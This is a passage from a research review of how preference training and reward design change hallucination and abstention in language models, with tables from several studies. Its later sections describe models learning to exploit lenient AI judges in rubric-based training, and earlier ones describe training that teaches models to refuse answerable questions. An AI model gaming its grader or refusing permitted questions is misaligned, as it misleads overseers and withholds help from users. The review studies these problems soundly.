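with λ at 100 in the main runs. Suppose β is 0.1 and m has reached 30. Under standard DPO, the pair's push on the model has fallen to about 5% of its maximum, because σ(−3) is 0.05. With the margin, it is still at 99.9%. F-DPO therefore keeps training on the difference between a true and a false answer long after standard DPO would have almost stopped.

The table gives hallucination rates on test prompts from the same collection. An answer counts as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini scores it below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

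| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in the two that started with by far the highest rates. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in every model, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before training, which contradicts the paper's claim of consistent improvement over the starting models.

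Further runs on five of the models support the explanation that wrongly ordered pairs cause harm. With label flipping but no margin, DPO brought Llama-3-8B's error rate back almost to its starting level, at 26.0%, and brought the other four models' rates below theirs. However, the researchers had added false answers and rebalanced the data before flipping the labels, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs, and the harm they cause, may differ in ordinary preference data.

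GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so F-DPO may have partly learned to write answers that the model scores highly. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human ratings on a sample. But GPT-4o-mini gave one answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer went along with a request for help in breaking encryption. The "hallucination rate" therefore counts some harmful answers as hallucinations, whether or not they contain false statements. Standard DPO did not use the factuality labels, so only the second problem affects its results.

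The AlpacaEval results are another reason to doubt the size of the effects. F-DPO raised Qwen3-8B's error rate on AlpacaEval from 1.7% to 3.0%, even though the same model provided the paper's headline fivefold reduction. Before training, the model's error rate was much higher on the Skywork prompts, at 42.4%. GPT-4o-mini had also rated almost half of Qwen3-8B's Skywork answers as inadequate, so the high rate may partly reflect incomplete answers or difficult prompts.

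Standard DPO also raised the error rate in six of the seven models on a second set of prompts, AlpacaEval, which supports the finding of harm. Most of the increases were small. The rate for Qwen2-7B, for example, rose from 2.0% to 2.4%, or about three more answers in 805. The largest increase was in Llama-3.2-1B, from 11.0% to 15.0%, although standard DPO had lowered that model's rate on the Skywork prompts.

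### Why the results differ

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a more favourable result for preference training. The researchers applied DPO to the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with a range of public preference datasets. Truthfulness and instruction following improved most, while factuality scores stayed within one point of each other. The paper interprets the flat scores as a sign that preference training is weak at teaching new facts, so its factuality measure probably tests stored knowledge. If so, the result agrees with GPT-4's nearly unchanged exam scores.

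Such a test would miss much of the harm that Lin and colleagues found, because a model choosing between fixed answers cannot add false details as it can when writing a biography. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, standard DPO left the accuracy of their SFT model almost unchanged, at 30.5% compared with 30.8%, even though it added eight false claims to the average biography.

Preference training can appear to raise or lower accuracy depending on the model it starts from. Chaduvula and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and found that standard DPO lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 47.2%. When they first ran SFT on factually correct answers, accuracy fell to 39.3%, and adding standard DPO then raised it to 45.2%, still below the original model. SFT caused most of the harm here, as it did in the experiment by Li and colleagues at Harvard.

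The preference data matter too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that synthetic datasets generally gave better results than human-annotated ones, especially on truthfulness. That may help explain why Tülu 2 improved while the Harvard models, trained on older human comparisons, did not. But the models and tests also differ, so the contrast doesn't show that AI labels make models more truthful than human labels do. The Harvard study tested truthfulness with multiple-choice questions and did not count errors in long answers. Lin and colleagues used AI ratings and still got more false claims.

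Researchers could separate the effect of length by matching the lengths of the two answers in each preference pair. Chen and colleagues did this when they trained a model with DPO on factual precision. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so without matching, the model learned to write much shorter answers. General preferences push towards longer answers. Training on general preferences between answers of similar length would show how many of the extra errors come from writing more and how many from preferring false claims to true ones.

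## Whether models make fewer errors by knowing more or by saying less

A model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong, so an error rate alone is hard to interpret. Suppose the patient on warfarin asks two models which medicines and foods to be careful with. One makes 10 claims, 9 of them correct, and the other makes 24, 18 of them correct. Factual precision is 90% for the short answer and 75% for the long one, but the long answer gives the patient twice as many correct warnings, along with six false claims instead of one.

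Whether a short or a long answer is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. Suppose each correct claim earns 1 point and each wrong claim loses c points. A short answer with 9 correct claims and 1 wrong one scores 9 − c, and a long answer with 18 correct claims and 6 wrong ones scores 18 − 6c. The long answer scores higher only when c is below 1.8.

A model's error rate can fall because it gives right answers where it used to give wrong ones, declines to answer, or leaves out details. Only the first suggests that the model knows more, and even then it may just be making better use of facts it had already learned. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. For long answers, they also have to count the correct claims.

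### When a guess pays

The same scoring rule shows when a model should abstain. Let p be the chance that its answer is right. Answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

p > c / (1 + c).

When c is 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 50% when c is 1, and when c is 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. The same rule applies to each claim in a long answer. The longer warfarin answer has 14 extra claims, of which 9 are correct. That is 64%, the threshold when c is 1.8.

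If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected score when the model's chance of being right exceeds (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). With a credit of 0.1 for abstaining and no penalty for errors, that threshold is 10%. The credit can also be negative. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked down refusals far more than factual errors, and a reward model trained on such ratings could score an answer that is almost certainly wrong above an honest "I don't know".

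### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this rule to explain why hallucinations persist after training. They first show that a pretrained model will make some errors even if its training text contains none.

They turn the language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. It accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a threshold probability, and the test statements are half true and half random errors. For any pretrained model, they prove that

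error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

V is the largest number of valid replies to any prompt, E is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. No classifier can do better than chance on the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, so the misclassification rate is near one half. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.5%. If δ is small, the model will nearly always state a wrong date.

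Researchers can estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear only once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds for facts that a model can't work out from a pattern. It also requires a small calibration error (δ), which pretraining tends to produce because a model could otherwise lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

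These errors are not inevitable after later training. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though its δ is large. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every language model must hallucinate. They list all possible models and inputs, then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's on the second, and so on. This shows that no model can match every conceivable set of truths. But they count any mismatch as a hallucination, including an abstention, so their proof doesn't refute the database example.

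Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as strictly right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its rubric can still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, so a developer who chooses between them by score will choose the one that guesses.

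"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) When the threshold is stated, a single model can score best at every setting. When the penalty is unstated, a model that abstains often scores best at some settings and one that rarely abstains scores best at others.

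Kalai and colleagues support their account of pretraining with proofs, but their account of later training is an argument about incentives. They did not train models under different grading rules to see whether hallucinations changed. The argument applies most directly to training against an answer key, because benchmark scores are not the reward in RLHF and raters can value caution. InstructGPT's labellers seem to have done so, since its reward model learned to favour hedging. Kalai and colleagues also credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They accept that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores the difference between a small error and a dangerous one.

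### What training does to confidence

A model can apply the abstention rule only if it has a usable estimate of p. GPT-4 was much better calibrated after pretraining than after the later stages of training, according to OpenAI's curves, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. They suggest that pretraining favours calibration because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, whereas reinforcement learning has a different objective.

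The optimal-policy formula shows how this can happen even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose a model meets many questions that look alike to it, and answers each with A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A is right 70% of the time, so the model is well calibrated. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it averages 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e^4, or about 55, and gives A more than 99% of the time. The model now answers more questions correctly, but its probabilities greatly overstate its reliability because A is still right only 70% of the time.

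Most users never see these probabilities. The patient sees only whether the model gives a dose, hedges or declines. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing this behaviour by asking the same questions with different stated confidence thresholds and checking whether the model's accuracy and error rates change as they should. They call a model that passes "behaviourally calibrated" and leave open whether existing models are. This test would be more informative about RLHF than GPT-4's curves, especially if researchers ran it on the same model before and after preference training.

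### Training on questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of training that gives no credit for abstaining. They used PPO to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 1 point and any other response earned 0, even though each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. A program checked the answers, so the experiment tested rule-based rewards rather than human feedback.

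The researchers then gave the models questions with no answer, such as a problem with a key number removed or a request to say where all aliens live. After training, every model refused less often on all three test sets. On one set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The abstention rule predicts this when c is 0.

In a second set of runs, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for refusing to answer them. The table compares the two kinds of training. SUM is the researchers' own set of 246 unanswerable problems, and SelfAware contains 1,032 unanswerable factual questions. The last column averages five tests of answerable problems, mostly in mathematics.

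| Model | Refusals on SUM, standard / with 10% unanswerable | Refusals on SelfAware | Average accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 73% | 1% / 94% | 52.8% / 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% / 90% | 9% / 99% | 53.4% / 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 75% | 1% / 70% | 33.8% / 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 1% | 16% / 35% | 49.4% / 47.2% |

Accuracy fell by two to four points on average. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

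The reward used by Shi and colleagues teaches models to recognise defective questions. On a solvable problem, refusing earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that finds the problem too hard loses nothing by guessing. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the reward doesn't require this.

Rewarding models for refusing unanswerable problems can also teach them to refuse too much. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and p the chance that the model solves an answerable one. Refusing earns an average reward of u, and answering earns (1 − u)p. If a model couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart and 10% were unanswerable, refusing would earn a higher average reward whenever p was below 11%. At 50%, refusing would always be at least as good as answering. The models tested could partly tell the problems apart,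 but with half of them unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable ones still fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

The 99% refusal rate on SelfAware does not show whether the model can tell unanswerable factual questions from answerable ones. All the factual questions in the study were unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%.

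### Credit for abstaining

A reward can also give credit for abstaining on a question that does have an answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a short answer that matched the correct one, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. To maximize its expected reward, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 10%.

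The experiments started from two finished models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-0530 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The next table divides the models' replies into right, wrong and neither. The last group should be mostly abstentions. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that these small models almost never answer correctly.

| Model and test | Right / wrong / neither, before | Right / wrong / neither, after |
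|---|---|---|
| MiMo, TriviaQA | 36.5% / 61.5% / 2.0% | 45.9% / 27.9% / 26.2% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 33.7% / 65.9% / 0.4% | 45.4% / 28.9% / 25.7% |
| MiMo, SimpleQA | 1.9% / 51.1% / 47.0% | 2.2% / 14.2% / 83.6% |
| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 2.7% / 70.6% / 26.7% | 1.8% / 13.0% / 85.2% |

Before this training, the two models answered almost the same share of SimpleQA questions correctly, but Qwen3's rate of wrong answers was 20 percentage points higher. Xiaomi's feedback may not explain the difference, because the released models also differ in pretraining text, demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, any of which could change how readily a model abstains. For the same reason, any developer's hallucination figures for a finished model can't isolate the effect of feedback, even when they count errors and abstentions separately.

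After the new training, both models made far fewer errors on SimpleQA, almost entirely because they declined to answer more often. The share of all questions answered correctly rose slightly in one model and fell in the other. When the trained models did answer, they were right 12% to 13% of the time, up from about 4%. That is consistent with a reward with a 10% threshold, but few patients would want a model to answer when it is so likely to be wrong.

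On TriviaQA, the models abstained more often, and their share of right answers rose by about ten percentage points. They had trained on other questions from the same collection, with a reward for matching its answers exactly, so some of the gain may come from practice with its format. MiMo's error rate on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 of 140 training steps, but its accuracy barely rose until later. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns to stop giving wrong answers more quickly than it learns to give right ones.

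Caution learned this way can depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to answer unanswerable questions with "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts and none of the test prompts. In testing, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. Developers can put the instruction in the system prompt, as the researchers recommend, but the result suggests that the model had not acquired a general ability to recognise what it doesn't know.

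### What long answers lose

For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave 1 point only if every claim had support, and subtracted up to 0.2 for thin content. The table shows correct and wrong claims per answer, calculated from the paper's precision figures and claim counts. FACTS Grounding supplies a document to answer from. FActScore and LongFact rely on the model's memory, the first for biographies and the second for a range of subjects.

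| Model and test | Correct / wrong claims, before | Correct / wrong claims, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, FActScore | 4.8 / 11.8 | 6.1 / 1.9 |
| Qwen3, LongFact | 20.3 / 2.3 | 14.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 / 1.4 | 3.9 / 0.3 |
| MiMo, FActScore | 3.8 / 15.9 | 3.1 / 8.2 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 19.7 / 3.6 | 14.5 / 1.4 |
| MiMo, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 / 2.1 | 5.1 / 0.3 |

Precision rose in all six rows, but the number of correct claims rose only for Qwen3's biographies. On LongFact, Qwen3 made six fewer correct claims and about two fewer wrong ones. Under the scoring rule used for the warfarin answers, that trade is worthwhile only if one false claim does more harm than about three correct ones do good.

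The all-or-nothing reward helps explain the loss. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims has about a 36% chance of earning the point, compared with about 77% for an answer with five. Cutting 15 claims gains the model about 0.41 points on average and loses it at most 0.2.

Some of the reported gains also depend on how the researchers scored abstentions. They counted a long answer as accurate if it contained no false claim, so refusals counted as accurate too. On this measure, Qwen3's accuracy on FActScore rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but the researchers report that the trained Qwen3 models refused about 30% of those questions. Perhaps 14% of the replies were therefore biographies with no errors. That is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the reported gain, and the test had only 100 questions.

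Two attempts to restore detail had mixed results. One gave a point to each new answer that a judge found more informative than the original model's. Answers did not become much longer, possibly because the original model's long answers contained so many false claims that the judge kept preferring the short ones. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

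### Credit for the right content

Rewarding quantity alone gives a warning about warfarin's bleeding risk no more credit than a remark about when the drug was discovered. In August 2026, a team that included several of the same researchers tried a more specific reward in *From Refuse to Richness*. For each question, two AI models independently listed the points a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists into a rubric of required and optional points. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points can add up to 0.2 only if the answer covers every required point. An answer about warfarin that covers three of four required points scores 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, however many optional points it includes.

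The researchers trained two small reasoning models with GRPO and varied only the reward. "Grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and "coverage" is the average rubric score. Both are averaged over four tests, some with a source text and some without. The row with detail and relevance shows results for a reward adapted from the one Chen and colleagues used.

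| Reward | Qwen3-4B: grounded / coverage / claims | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: grounded / coverage / claims |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% / 0.46 / 16.0 | 20.6% / 0.36 / 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% / 0.33 / 11.7 | 51.2% / 0.16 / 8.6 |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 30.8% / 0.42 / 19.9 | 49.6% / 0.22 / 8.9 |
| Grounding and rubric | 25.8% / 0.48 / 23.0 | 49.9% / 0.46 / 17.3 |
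| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 27.3% / 0.50 / 24.9 | 38.2% / 0.46 / 17.8 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% / 0.55 / 36.0 | 14.9% / 0.53 / 34.5 |

With grounding as the only reward, both models learned to say less. The DeepSeek model's answers became much more reliable, but they contained fewer than half as many claims and covered less than half as much of the required content. The effect carried over to creative writing, where factual support hardly matters, and Qwen3's win rate fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

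Training on the rubric alone had the opposite effect. The number of claims roughly doubled, and more answers contained unsupported sentences than before training. Coverage is therefore not a reliable measure of accuracy, because an answer can include a required point along with invented claims.

Combining the two rewards improved grounding and coverage in both models, but the size of the trade-off varied. For the DeepSeek model, adding the rubric lowered grounding by about one point and nearly tripled coverage. For Qwen3, it erased most of the gain in grounding. The researchers favour the version with a relevance term because it also improved creative writing in both models. A developer who cared mainly about supported facts might reasonably choose the simpler combination for the DeepSeek model, where it scored 12 points higher on grounding with almost the same coverage.

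AI models wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, and in some cases the same or closely related models did both, so any point they all missed would go unnoticed.

None of the rewards made the models reliable at writing biographies from memory. Almost every answer still contained at least one unsupported sentence. *From Refuse to Richness* attributes this to how little the models know about the people in the test, and suggests improving that knowledge, using retrieval, or designing training for such questions.

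## What is rewarded in specialist text, and who judges it

A rubric can reward the right content only if somebody knows what that content is, and in a specialist field few people do. Suppose the patient on warfarin asks how much paracetamol is safe, and a model replies with an exact daily limit, advice to have a blood test and a reference to a journal article. Even if the model invented the limit and the article, the reply is on topic and as specific as a pharmacist would expect. A reader who can't check the dose may well prefer it to a vaguer reply that is true.

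Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, measured how closely lay readers' ratings follow accuracy. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers highly accurate and 44% less accurate. Lay participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how well they understood a sample of the answers. The less accurate AI answers averaged 4.56, the highly accurate ones 4.53 and the doctors' answers 4.32.

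In another experiment, participants found the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. Their ratings probably partly reflected accuracy, since only the accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on validity. The less accurate answers also included some that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" rather than wrong.

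### Six sources of reward

Developers look for substitutes for expert judgement because it is expensive. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave each dietitian and psychologist a $75 gift card for comparing 25 pairs of answers, or $3 a pair. They paid lay raters about $12 an hour. Lambert estimates that a preference from an AI judge costs less than a cent.

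| Source of reward | What it captures | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rankings | Errors and omissions that a specialist notices | The reason for each choice | Dollars per comparison |
| Users' ratings | Clarity, tone and apparent usefulness | Errors the user can't detect, and harm that comes later | Almost nothing |
| AI judges | Any quality that a prompt can describe | Facts the judge has wrong | Under a cent per comparison |
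| Weighted sums of automatic scores | Whatever has a formula, such as reading level | Whatever has none, such as tact | Little per answer, after the developer has built and weighted the scores |
| Rubric rewards | Content that a particular question requires | Faults that nobody listed | A rubric for every question, plus an AI judge to apply it |
| Checkable answers | Whether the final answer is right | The explanation and any missing warnings | Little per answer, but somebody must supply the key |

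In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) combined two of these sources to train a model to ask for missing details before answering medical and mathematical questions. A patient's question about chest pain, for example, might omit age and medical history. The model loses 2 points if it answers too early and 0.8 if it asks about nothing on the list of missing details. It gains 0.8 for asking about some of them and 1 for asking about all. A correct final answer then earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The answer key checks accuracy, while the list rewards a form of relevance that the key can't measure. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

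### PatientEase

Nasimov, Abdusalomov and colleagues (2025), in *PatientEase*, describe a system that rewrites rehabilitation instructions in plain language. It retrieves similar texts, passes a draft through several specialised rewriting steps and has a final stage of reinforcement learning with PPO. The reward for a rewrite is

R = w₁ · R_read + w₂ · R_meaning + w₃ · R_fact.

R_read is exp(−FKGL/τ). FKGL is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs from the length of sentences and words, and τ sets how steeply the score falls as the text gets harder. R_meaning is the similarity between the original and the rewrite after each is converted into a list of numbers. R_fact is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite follows from the original.

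Each score can miss errors. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" have practically the same reading level. R_fact measures faithfulness to the original, not accuracy, and it can miss omissions because a text that leaves out a warning may still follow from one that includes it. One published example turns "Encourage diaphragmatic breathing techniques to reduce dyspnea during exertion" into "Teach belly breathing to help with shortness of breath". The rewrite is easy to read, but it leaves out exertion and still addresses the therapist rather than the patient.

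Despite the name RLHF, people gave only a small part of the training feedback. A panel of language models rated the rewrites, and Nasimov and colleagues trained a smaller reward model on the pooled ratings. Clinicians and patient educators checked small batches.

People had a larger role in the final evaluation. Thirty-five raters, including physiotherapists, nurses and patients who had recently had stroke or gait therapy, scored 200 rewrites from 1 to 5 for flow, clarity and trustworthiness. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

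The automatic tests used 1,000 sentences. The main metric, SARI, compares the words a system keeps, adds and deletes with those in human simplifications. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and the entailment metric uses a clinical classifier to predict whether the rewrite is faithful.

| System | SARI | Grade level | BERTScore | Entailment | Human rating for simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
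| PatientEase | 52.7 | 5.9 | 91.4 | 92.1% | 4.6 |
| PatientEase without reinforcement learning | 44.2 | 7.6 | 88.5 | 85.1% | 3.9 |
| PatientEase without the rewriting steps | 45.3 | 6.4 | 87.9 | 86.4% | 4.0 |
| Lay-SciFive-RLHF, the best rival on SARI | 47.3 | 6.6 | 90.8 | 90.5% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 43.1 | 8.9 | 91.8 | 89.1% | 3.9 |

The comparison with and without reinforcement learning isolates that stage better than most published results do. Entailment rose by seven points while the text became almost two grades easier, so simplifying the text did not make it less faithful in this system. But the reward consisted of reading level, similarity and entailment, so a model that had learned to exploit those scores would also improve on them. The human rating is more independent evidence, although it concerns simplicity rather than faithfulness. Nasimov and colleagues don't publish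 separate figures for trustworthiness or distinguish the clinicians' scores from the patients'. They also don't say how they calculated kappa, a measure for two raters, from 35 people.

The paper has other weaknesses. It claims 15 rival systems but lists 13 in its table. The text reports 91.2% entailment, close to PatientEase's own score, for a further system built from several cooperating models, but the table omits that system. Part of the training text was synthetic. The table of sample rewrites contains only ten different instructions, most of them printed several times. The paper also gives no values for τ or the three weights, which is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to reuse the method.

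### How weights decide

Suppose text A scores 0.9 for readability, 0.8 for preserved meaning and 0.6 for factual safety, and text B scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are

A: 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81
B: 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.73.

Training would then favour the more readable but less safe text. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, B scores higher, at 0.835 to A's 0.72. A scores higher whenever the weight on readability is more than about 1.17 times the weight on safety. Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real training when they changed the weight on relevance.

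The scale of each score matters as much as its weight. If τ is 10, moving from grade 7.6 to grade 5.9 raises R_read by about 0.09. If τ is 2, the same change raises it by only 0.03, which has the same effect as cutting the weight on readability by two thirds.

Any weighted sum also allows a high score on one quality to make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable when the low score comes from a slightly clumsy sentence, but not when it comes from a dangerous dose. A developer could instead set a minimum score for factual safety and reject every text below it. A minimum of 0.9 would rule out A, however readable it was.

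### Rubrics as Rewards

Automatic scores such as reading level apply the same test to every text, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate test for each question. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had GPT-4o turn reference answers to about 20,000 medical questions into lists of yes-or-no criteria, averaging 7.5 per question. GPT-4o labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

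They tried two ways of scoring answers. In the explicit version, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Training used GRPO, with 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, a chemical unit of quantity, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has seven criteria, with weights that add up to 5.3. Two are essential (the formula and the dose), three are important (the reason for a partial dose, the working and the patient's data), one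 is optional and one is a pitfall.

Suppose one answer recommends a dose of 150 and explains why, but shows no working. It earns 1.0 for the dose, 0.7 for the reason and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, which is 2.6 out of 5.3, or 49%. Another answer uses the formula and the patient's data correctly, explains the blood results and recommends the full 780. It earns 2.0, or 38%. The criterion for showing the working also requires the answer to mention the reduced dose. If the judge overlooks that requirement and awards the 0.7 anyway, the second answer rises to 51% and beats the safe one, even though its dose is five times as high.

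Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The table shows results for versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric versions used implicit scoring.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
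| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the gain over the plain rating seems to come from giving the judge expert content to compare with the answer. A reference answer alone raised the score by eight points, and turning it into a rubric added another four. Rubrics written without a reference beat the reference-based rating by only 0.3 points, though this gap was reported as significant.

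In a related set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. The labels may have mattered little because most criteria were alike in rewarding the presence of some piece of content. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that AI-written pitfalls are too vague to penalise real mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so we can't tell from the results whether the models had learned to exploit it.

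### How models exploit rubrics

A year later, another team at Scale AI examined this possibility in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a similar Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. A panel of three leading AI models then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

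On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. On HealthBench, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450 with GPT-4o-mini, while with the stronger judge it was still improving at the end.

The most common error, in about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. Judges also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for mentioning the general topic instead of the specific fact. Both judges made these types of error in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many errors.

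Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without them, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what rubrics reward. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, and only 8.6% to criteria that checked correctness or ruled something out. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer about warfarin should mention, but can't list every false statement it might make. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%, but a model can still gain points by writing more.

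This is strong evidence that a higher rubric score can accompany worse answers, but a panel of AI models judged them worse. The panel agrees with experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check doesn't cover its overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test whether adding negative criteria would fix the problem.

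Other researchers are trying to detect exploitation of the judge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. If the training judge were equally lenient throughout, the gap would stay constant, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model begins to exploit each one.

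### How far judges agree

Expert judgement is the usual standard for all these substitutes, yet experts often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

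Lenient or strict physicians explain little of this disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the rate of disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the patient's question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer who collects expert feedback may therefore gain more from providing fuller case details than from excluding unusual raters, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

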